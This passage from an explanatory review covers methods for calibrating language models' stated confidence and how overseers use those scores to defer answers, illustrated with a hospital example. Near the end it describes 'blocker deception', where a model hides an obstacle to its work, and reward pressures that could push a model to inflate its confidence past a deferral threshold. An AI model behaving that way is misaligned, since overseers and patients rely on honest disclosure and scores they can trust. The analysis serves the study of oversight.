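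DCPO did not remove the clusters either. Ma and colleagues describe its confidence as balanced and continuous, based on a chart whose logarithmic scale makes rare values look more common than they are. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single confidence value accounted for 59% of DCPO's answers on mathematics and 44% on unfamiliar datasets.

### CalibSFT: a wider starting range

If rare numbers get too little signal, one remedy is to make them common before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues do this with a round of supervised fine-tuning that they call CalibSFT:

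1. Sample 50 answers to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions and mark them right or wrong.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own mark. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30.
3. Write the target into the answer in place of the confidence the model stated.
4. Select the same number of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
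5. Fine-tune the model on the selected answers. It learns the confidence from all of them, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.
6. Run RLCR or another method as usual.

The second step gives the success rate half the weight, the most it can have while every right answer still has a higher target than every wrong one. The average target for a question also equals the model's success rate on it. This no longer holds after the selection in the fourth step, which pulls the overall average towards 0.5. The effect was visible on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the fine-tuned model was right 95% of the time but its ECE had risen from 0.034 before fine-tuning to 0.306. RLCR training then lowered it to 0.028.

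The models had been trained only on mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested them on eight unfamiliar datasets, covering trivia, questions about passages, multi-step factual questions and reasoning puzzles.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
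| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.728 |

Supervised training alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse than in the untrained model. Reinforcement learning restored the ranking, and the two together did best. Repeating the RLCR runs with three random seeds gave almost the same results.

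Much of the improvement in ECE on unfamiliar data could come from moving confidence towards the middle of the scale. Judging by the published accuracies, a model that stated 0.5 for every answer would have had an average ECE of about 0.18 on these datasets, the same as CalibSFT followed by RLCR. Its Brier score would have been 0.25, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.232. On the mathematics sets, the trained model had an ECE of 0.086, against about 0.18 for a constant 0.5, so there it had learned to adjust its confidence to difficulty.

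The ranking results also suggest that clustering was not the main obstacle to telling right answers from wrong ones. On the unfamiliar datasets, the three most common confidence values covered 66% of the RLCR model's answers without CalibSFT and 10% with it, but AUROC rose by only 0.02.

It is unclear how much the balanced selection of targets helps. Before any reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on unbalanced targets used far fewer values than one fine-tuned on balanced targets, but it ranked answers slightly better (AUROC 0.817 against 0.799). Wang and colleagues balanced the targets because reinforcement learning needs a wide range of values to explore, but they don't report the same comparison after reinforcement learning.

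CalibSFT also requires a lot of compute. Sampling the answers took 147 hours of GPU time, more than the 127 hours for RLCR itself, although the same answers can be reused for several training methods. Sampling ten answers per question would reduce the sampling time to about 32 hours.

### CREDO: confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues attribute the clustering to models writing their confidence as text. The model samples the number it writes at random from its output probabilities. If a model states 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time for the same answer, the randomness adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score compared with always stating 0.7. Sampling also limits training, because the model gets feedback on the number it stated but no direct signal about whether a slightly higher or lower one would have been better.

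Their method, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), uses Chuang and colleagues' form of self-report, in which confidence is the relative probability of two reserved tokens. The model answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then reaches the position where one of the two tokens belongs.

Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned on a fixed set of answers, but CREDO trains the tokens during reinforcement learning, on the model's latest answers. It minimises $(c - t)^2$ directly, where $c$ is the confidence and $t$ is the same kind of mixed target as in DCPO. Every answer therefore indicates whether the confidence was too high or too low, and by how much, even if the model has never given a low value before. The training signal is proportional to $(c-t)\,c(1-c)$, so it still weakens near the ends of the scale. The factor $c(1-c)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95.

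CREDO also uses the model's confidence to train its answers. It gives more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising, such as confident mistakes. In one run, removing this weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on programming, then did the reverse. They also computed a finer-grained confidence for the other methods by averaging all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit it wrote. The last row of the table, calculated from CREDO's published accuracies, is for a constant confidence of 0.5.

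| Confidence from | ECE, mathematics to code | ECE, code to mathematics | AUROC, code to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.734 |
| The same, finer reading | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.826 |
| RLCR | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.815 |
| The same, finer reading | 0.232 | 0.172 | 0.833 |
| DCPO | 0.330 | 0.205 | 0.755 |
| The same, finer reading | 0.275 | 0.203 | 0.835 |
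| CREDO | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.500 |

In both directions, CREDO was the best calibrated method and the only one that beat the constant. Its error still rose when the task changed. The model trained on code had an ECE of 0.064 on code and 0.117 on mathematics. Code and mathematics are also fairly similar tasks, since both require working out an answer that a program can check. Fan and colleagues did not test CREDO on factual questions, where Wang and colleagues found the largest errors for models trained on mathematics.

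The finer reading improved AUROC for all three older methods in both directions, so writing a single digit had lost some information about which answers were right. It barely changed ECE, except for DCPO on code. The models had also learned the wrong level of confidence, which a more precise reading could not correct.

Fan and colleagues then varied the two parts of CREDO separately and tested each version on the kind of task it had trained on. Neither part alone matched the full method, which had an ECE of 0.094 on mathematics. Using the two tokens but training them only with a reward gave an ECE of 0.262, and training the averaged digits directly gave 0.251.

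Fan and colleagues also tested a version that resembles an external predictor. They trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning and added a small classifier that predicted correctness from the same position in the output. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.106, almost as good as CREDO's, but on code it was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO. Much of CREDO's benefit on mathematics may therefore come from direct training on right and wrong answers, which is also used for external predictors. Fan and colleagues did not report how well the classifier transferred to the other task.

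### What calibration training changes inside a model

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of such training inside a model. The reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

They first compared the model's output probabilities before and after training at each position in the text. Training mainly changed the probabilities at the digit that gives the confidence, and hardly changed those in the reasoning. They then compared the internal representations at that digit before and after training, layer by layer, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. The similarity stayed close to 1 throughout the network.

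The difference was in how the last layers turned those representations into a number. Before training, they put most of the probability on high digits whether the answer was right or wrong, but after training, they favored low digits for many wrong answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of its own reliability and that training taught it to express that signal. Lin and colleagues' results with GPT-3 suggested the same.

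The same researchers also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. This changed the late layers much more than training for a report at the end of an answer did. The end-of-answer report may therefore be easier to learn, because the model has to change less.

These results are also evidence against a strong reading of Wang and colleagues' argument. Reinforcement learning with the same reward as RLCR moved the model away from the high values it had reported most often. On five sets of factual questions, the untrained model gave a confidence above 0.5 to 88.5% of its wrong answers, and the trained model to only 3.2%. But the trained model was right only about a quarter of the time, so the reward penalized high confidence heavily on most questions, and clustering on low values would have produced much of this drop.

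Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared their trained report with temperature scaling. The trained report had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.185 for a single temperature and 0.166 for a temperature that varied with the input. But temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, which severely limits it when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. A Platt rule would have been a fairer comparison because it could have assigned about 0.25 to every answer.

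### Dependence on how one asks

Measured confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Kim and Kang showed that token probabilities change with the prompt, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence depends on the format. Agreement among repeated answers separated reliable from unreliable answers about twice as well as stated confidence, but took roughly ten times as much computation.

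The format can even determine whether a model gives an estimate at all. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined 1,260 responses from six models that had worked on a child-welfare prediction task. It asked the models for their confidence both as a percentage and as a category. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" for the percentage but chose a category. The reverse happened in only four cases.

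Training does not remove this dependence. Wang and colleagues trained RLCR models with several formats and tested them on the eight unfamiliar datasets. ECE was 0.241 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", which they counted as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and 0.328 with two-decimal probabilities. The labels look better calibrated partly because they cannot express a confidence above 0.75. They ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.642 against 0.687 for the probabilities.

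### A fault of self-reports or of their training

Trained self-reports cluster on a few values mainly because of how developers currently train them. The model already favors a few values before this training, and the clusters persist because reinforcement learning scores only the numbers the model writes. Self-reports don't have to cluster, since CalibSFT and CREDO both spread the values widely while the model still reports its own confidence.

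The dependence of self-reports on format is harder to train away, but token probabilities also change with the prompt. A hospital can limit the problem by asking for confidence in exactly the same way in testing and in use. If it switched from percentages to categories, its threshold of 0.9 would no longer apply.

The wrong level of confidence on new tasks is a separate problem from clustering. It remained after CalibSFT removed most of the clustering, and separately trained classifiers have it too. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that better training can reduce it in transfer between mathematics and code. But neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared their methods on unfamiliar tasks with a Platt rule or a full external correctness model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simple external correction could have matched.

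## What each signal tells an overseer when a model is out of its depth

An overseer uses confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. A better ECE or Brier score doesn't always improve those decisions. Rescaling a single confidence score changes how many answers clear a threshold, but not which answers rank lowest.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Suppose the hospital's model has answered 100 questions about newborns, 70 of them correctly. It gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 12 of those were wrong. It gave 25 answers a confidence of 0.90, with 10 wrong, and 15 answers a confidence of 0.80, with 8 wrong. The hospital accepts answers with a confidence of 0.9 or above and sends the rest to the pharmacist.

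| Correction | New scores of the three groups | Answers deferred | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 15 | 22 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.997, 0.99, 0.94 | 0 | 30 |
| Temperature of 1.2 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.76 | 40 | 12 |
| Platt rule fitted on these answers | 0.79, 0.64, 0.44 | 100 | 0 |

No other temperature, and no other Platt rule with a positive slope, can produce a fifth outcome. If $g$ is a strictly increasing rule and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

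$$g(s) \ge \tau \iff s \ge g^{-1}(\tau).$$

Rescaling the scores therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold. A temperature of 1.2 with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the same answers as the original scores with a threshold of about 0.933. Shen proves that rescaling preserves the ranking of answers, as do Afrin and Shihab, so it cannot change AUROC or the trade-off between the number of answers accepted and their error rate.

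A trained self-report can change the order of the answers, because it gives each one a new score. Suppose it gives 0.9 or more to 60 of the same answers, of which only 4 are wrong. The pharmacist still checks 40 answers but now catches 26 of the 30 errors, compared with 18 at the temperature of 1.2. An external correctness model can also reorder the answers, because it reads the question. But the new order can be worse, as when supervised training alone lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets.

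Some outside corrections do affect the order of scores. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, gives many different scores the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. This leaves an overseer with fewer places to put a threshold.

A hospital can also change the order by fitting separate rules for adults and newborns. An adult answer at 0.92 might stay near 0.92 while a newborn answer at 0.95 drops to 0.79, which puts the newborn answer behind the adult one in the combined list. The order within each group stays the same. The hospital needs to know which group each question belongs to and to have graded answers from both groups.

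### Ranking and level

Suppose the pharmacist has time to check 40 answers out of every 100. The hospital should send the 40 most likely to be wrong, which requires only a good ranking. The confidence values don't matter, so temperature scaling makes no difference. A trained self-report or an external correctness model can improve the ranking, and often keeps some of that advantage when the subject changes.

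The level matters when the hospital accepts everything above a threshold. If a check costs $r$ and an accepted error costs $L$, accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L \le r, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If the loss from an error is ten times the loss from a check, the threshold is 0.9. The 60 newborn answers at 0.95 are above it, but only 80% of them are right. Accepting all 60 has an expected loss of 120 (12 errors at 10 each), while checking them all would have a loss of 60.

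Post-hoc calibration meets this second need if the hospital can fit it on graded newborn answers. The fitted Platt rule in the table correctly shows that no group reaches 90% accuracy. A rule fitted on adults can't be relied on in the same way. In Afrin and Shihab's first set of transfers, Platt scaling fitted on the source data made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. A trained self-report gives its own confidence level, but on a new task that level tends to stay too close to the model's accuracy in training.

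Afrin and Shihab also measured how calibration affects decisions. They accepted an answer when its score was at least 0.5 and gave each deferral a penalty of 0.5. A Platt rule fitted on the other seven domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. The size of the increase is doubtful. A threshold of 0.5 is right if an accepted error has a penalty of 1, but then the average could not exceed 0.685 with 37% of answers accepted. An increase is still plausible, because a rule that lowers scores everywhere also defers many correct answers.

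### Selective question answering under domain shift

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, as the hospital would face after opening a neonatal unit. They trained BERT to find answers in SQuAD passages. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset the developers had no examples of.

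The model was right on about 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of questions from each of the five other datasets. Kamath and colleagues compared its highest answer probability with a separate random forest that predicted whether the answer was correct. The random forest used seven inputs: passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, which represented unfamiliar questions that the developers could foresee.

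The table shows the largest share of questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

| Confidence from | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Answer probability, with the answering model also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
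| Predictor trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The probabilities failed mainly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the unfamiliar data. When all the test questions came from one kind of data, the answer probability did almost as well as the predictor. When the questions were mixed, it ranked some unfamiliar questions above SQuAD questions that the model was more likely to get right. A single temperature could not have fixed this, because it would have adjusted the probabilities for both kinds of question in the same way.

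The predictor avoided the problem partly by using passage length, which differed between datasets. Without that input, it could answer 51.7% of questions at 80% accuracy and lost more than half its gain over the answer probability. Removing the model's own probabilities reduced the share to 24.6%.

The gain also depended on which third dataset was used. TriviaQA and SearchQA each helped with the other, since both use web snippets, but nothing helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. If the extra labelled examples came from the test dataset itself, training the answering model on them and using its own probabilities worked better. These figures measure only ranking, because Kamath and colleagues chose each threshold using the test answers, whereas a hospital would have to set its threshold in advance.

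Kamath and colleagues also took a signal from the answering model itself. They ran it 30 times on each question with random parts of the network switched off, which multiplied the computation by 30, and averaged the probability of its answer. Used alone, this average let the model answer 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy, a larger share than with the predictor. Adding it to the predictor's inputs raised the share to 60.0%.

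Trained reports have done better in later work with language models. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests on unfamiliar datasets, an overseer using RLCR could accept about twice as many answers as one using a separate classifier, at the same error rate. CREDO's trained report also ranked answers best when the task changed from code to mathematics. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so their comparison doesn't test the problem Kamath and colleagues identified, which arises when familiar and unfamiliar questions share one threshold.

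### Certified deferral

An overseer may want a guarantee about the error rate of accepted answers. Shen's August 2026 study shows what such a guarantee requires for small models that state their confidence in words. It tests eleven models on ARC-Challenge's school science questions and TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, for 22 model-task pairs in total.

Because temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, its error has a lower limit when every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below it:

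$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Eight of the 22 pairs came within about one percentage point of this limit. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the limit was 0.276 and the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.060 but left the AUROC at 0.477, so the corrected confidence was still useless for choosing answers to check.

Shen's certificate then works by counting errors:

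1. Grade 200 answers from the task on which the model will be used.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the $n$ answers at or above it and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Find the highest error rate $u$ that is still compatible with so few errors.
4. Accept the lowest threshold for which $u$ is within the permitted error rate. If there is none, defer everything.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact limit for a proportion. With $m$ candidate thresholds and a permitted 5% chance that the guarantee fails, $u$ solves

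$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,u) \le k] = \frac{0.05}{m}.$$

Dividing by $m$ allows for the fact that someone who tries many thresholds may find one that looks good by luck.

Suppose all 200 answers clear the threshold and 16 are wrong, an observed error rate of 8%. If the hospital had fixed the threshold in advance, it could claim an error rate of at most about 12%. If it had chosen among 20 thresholds, that limit would rise to about 15%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 20 candidates, it would need no more than 8 errors in the 200 answers, or 4%.

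Only three of the 22 pairs passed at a permitted error rate of 20%, and none passed at 10%. At 20%, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the ARC questions, with 8.1% errors on the test set, and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, with 14.2% errors. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of the ARC questions, with 10.8% errors. More graded answers would help the strongest models, but in most cases the stated confidence ranked answers too poorly to isolate a safe subset.

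In one case from TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered a legal question about domestic violence with a confidence of 0.90. The Platt rule lowered this to 0.696, below the certified threshold of 0.702, and the system deferred the question, which the model had answered incorrectly. The correction made the threshold easier to read as a level of accuracy, but the system would have deferred the question without it, because the certificate would have selected the same answers from the raw scores.

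The guarantee assumes that the answers in use come from the same distribution as the 200 graded ones, and that they are independent of each other. Shen states that it does not hold under a distribution shift. To see how much this matters, Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% error rate and applied them to TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the same test with a temperature fitted separately on each task.

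| Model | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Accepted, with a temperature per task | Errors, with a temperature per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none accepted |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Every transferred threshold exceeded the permitted 20%. The separate temperatures used labels from TruthfulQA but brought only Gemma3-12B close to the target. Llama3.1-8B stated high confidence for both right and wrong answers, so no rescaling could separate the two.

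The best correction also differed greatly between the two tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A hospital that fitted its rule on questions like those in ARC would have left the model's confidence almost unchanged on questions designed to mislead it.

The certificate could work with any score, including a trained self-report or the output of an external correctness model. A score that ranks answers better would let an overseer approve more of them with the same number of labels, but those labels would still have to come from the new domain.

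### Stated confidence in leading models

Most of the models in these experiments are small. For leading models, the longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The calibration score is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in ECE, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

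When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models answered less than 10% of its questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, last updated in September 2026, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Two other models are both about 46.5% accurate, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%.

Much of this improvement can come from higher accuracy alone. OpenAI's o1 model stated an average confidence of 93% in its early tests. A model that still stated 93% on every question but was right 54.8% of the time would have a calibration error of about 38%, the same as the leading model's. The model with an error of 20% must have stated an average confidence of no more than about 67%. The calibration error doesn't show whether it lowered its confidence more on the questions it got wrong.

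OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34%, compared with 83% for o1, but most of that improvement came from spreading the confidence scores out. When Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's scores with random numbers between 0 and 100 in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, the error rose only to 36%.

The same model, o3, was too cautious on easy questions. On GSM8K's school mathematics, it was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%. Its average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was rightly lower, at 55%, but that was a fall of only 29 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 76. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of more recent models, likewise found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

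Humanity's Last Exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its answers wrong when its confidence is 0.9, and a test made up of the questions it got wrong makes it look badly overconfident. The effect is strongest for the models used to select the questions and weaker for newer ones. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

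Some of the same models look better on a different test. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The others covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books.

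With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of about 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

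On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, which is the chance of guessing correctly. These models can therefore signal ignorance when a question's form shows that the answer is unknowable. A question about a newborn's dose looks like any other question about doses, so this ability may not help the hospital.

Claude Opus 4.6's calibration also varied with the questions. It was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 46%, which almost certainly reflects overconfidence. An overseer who lowered the confidence threshold for accepting answers after the first test would have accepted more wrong answers on the second.

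### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also signal ignorance by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

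The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. In October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

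The top of the range is even higher. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%, which is 69% of the questions it did not get right.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Its full answers were right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. But it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with about a tenth for Claude Fable 5.1. A hospital with a pharmacist on hand might still prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right.

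The hallucination rate doesn't account for the probabilities a model states. Suppose a model answers every question, states 10% whenever it is guessing, and is right on a tenth of its guesses. Its guesses are perfectly calibrated, and an overseer could easily defer them, but its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0% and is useless. Abstention resembles deferral at a threshold that the developer has built into the model and that the overseer can't read or directly change.

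The rates can change quickly between models from the same developer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had lowered OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. That suggests a change more in when the model answers than in what it knows. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

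Developers' own hallucination figures can differ widely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, on the same day, 2%. A rate calculated over all answers will be much lower than one calculated only over the questions a model fails, so two figures called hallucination rates may measure different things.

More reasoning does not reliably help a model to abstain. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues covering many kinds of unanswerable question, training models to reason can make them abstain less well and give confident false answers. On ConfidenceBench, more reasoning was associated with better calibration. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at standard effort, though it rose slightly to 0.121 at high effort. The two findings are compatible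 because the first concerns the effect of training, while the second concerns how much a trained model reasons. The benchmarks also measure different behavior, since a model may state low confidence and answer anyway.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model, has a section on a related problem, "blocker deception", in which a model doesn't disclose an obstacle to its work. If the hospital's model could not open the dosing guideline and answered from memory without saying so, a confidence score at the end of the answer would be a poor substitute for that disclosure.

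### Training incentives and control of the signal

A self-report is an output of the model, so the developer's training rewards can shape it. For example, if training rewards only right answers, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If training also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as the AA-Omniscience net score does, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, so guessing is better only when $p$ is above 0.5. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore have very different hallucination rates.

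Stated confidence can shift in the same way. RLCR's reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$. Suppose the people or models that grade the answers also slightly prefer confident ones, which adds $bq$ to the reward. The expected reward becomes

$$2pq - q^2 + bq,$$

which is highest at $q = p + b/2$, or at 1 if that is smaller. With $b = 0.2$, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets a stated confidence of 0.6, and every answer with a chance of 90% or more gets 1.

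An outside rule fitted on graded answers could largely undo the first effect by mapping 0.6 back to about 0.5. It could not undo the second, because answers with a 90% chance and a 99% chance of being right now have the same score, and no rule that sees only the score can separate them. The pressure to report higher scores would be stronger if a deployed system accepted answers scored 0.9 or higher and the developer rewarded the model for completed tasks. Raising a score from 0.89 to 0.90 would then keep the answer from being sent to a person.

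The overseer controls an outside calibrator. The hospital chooses the graded answers, fits the rule and can inspect it, and the developer's rewards don't change the rule itself. This is an advantage when the hospital didn't train the model and doesn't know how the developer trained it. An external correctness model is just as independent, as long as nobody uses its scores as a reward for training the answering model.

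That control doesn't extend to the score the rule receives. Han and colleagues added a line to o3's prompt asking it to explain its confidence. On GSM8K, the confidences below 50% disappeared and the calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although accuracy hardly changed. A temperature fitted with the old prompt would have been wrong for the new one. Replacing the model causes the same problem. Among the model-task pairs in Shen's study that temperature scaling could calibrate, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for all pairs, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each pair.

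The developer also influences the score when it is based on token probabilities, because post-training tends to make them overconfident. A hospital that relies on an outside rule would therefore have to refit it whenever the developer updates the model or hospital staff change the prompt. Between refits, the hospital would also have to grade some accepted answers to detect unannounced changes.
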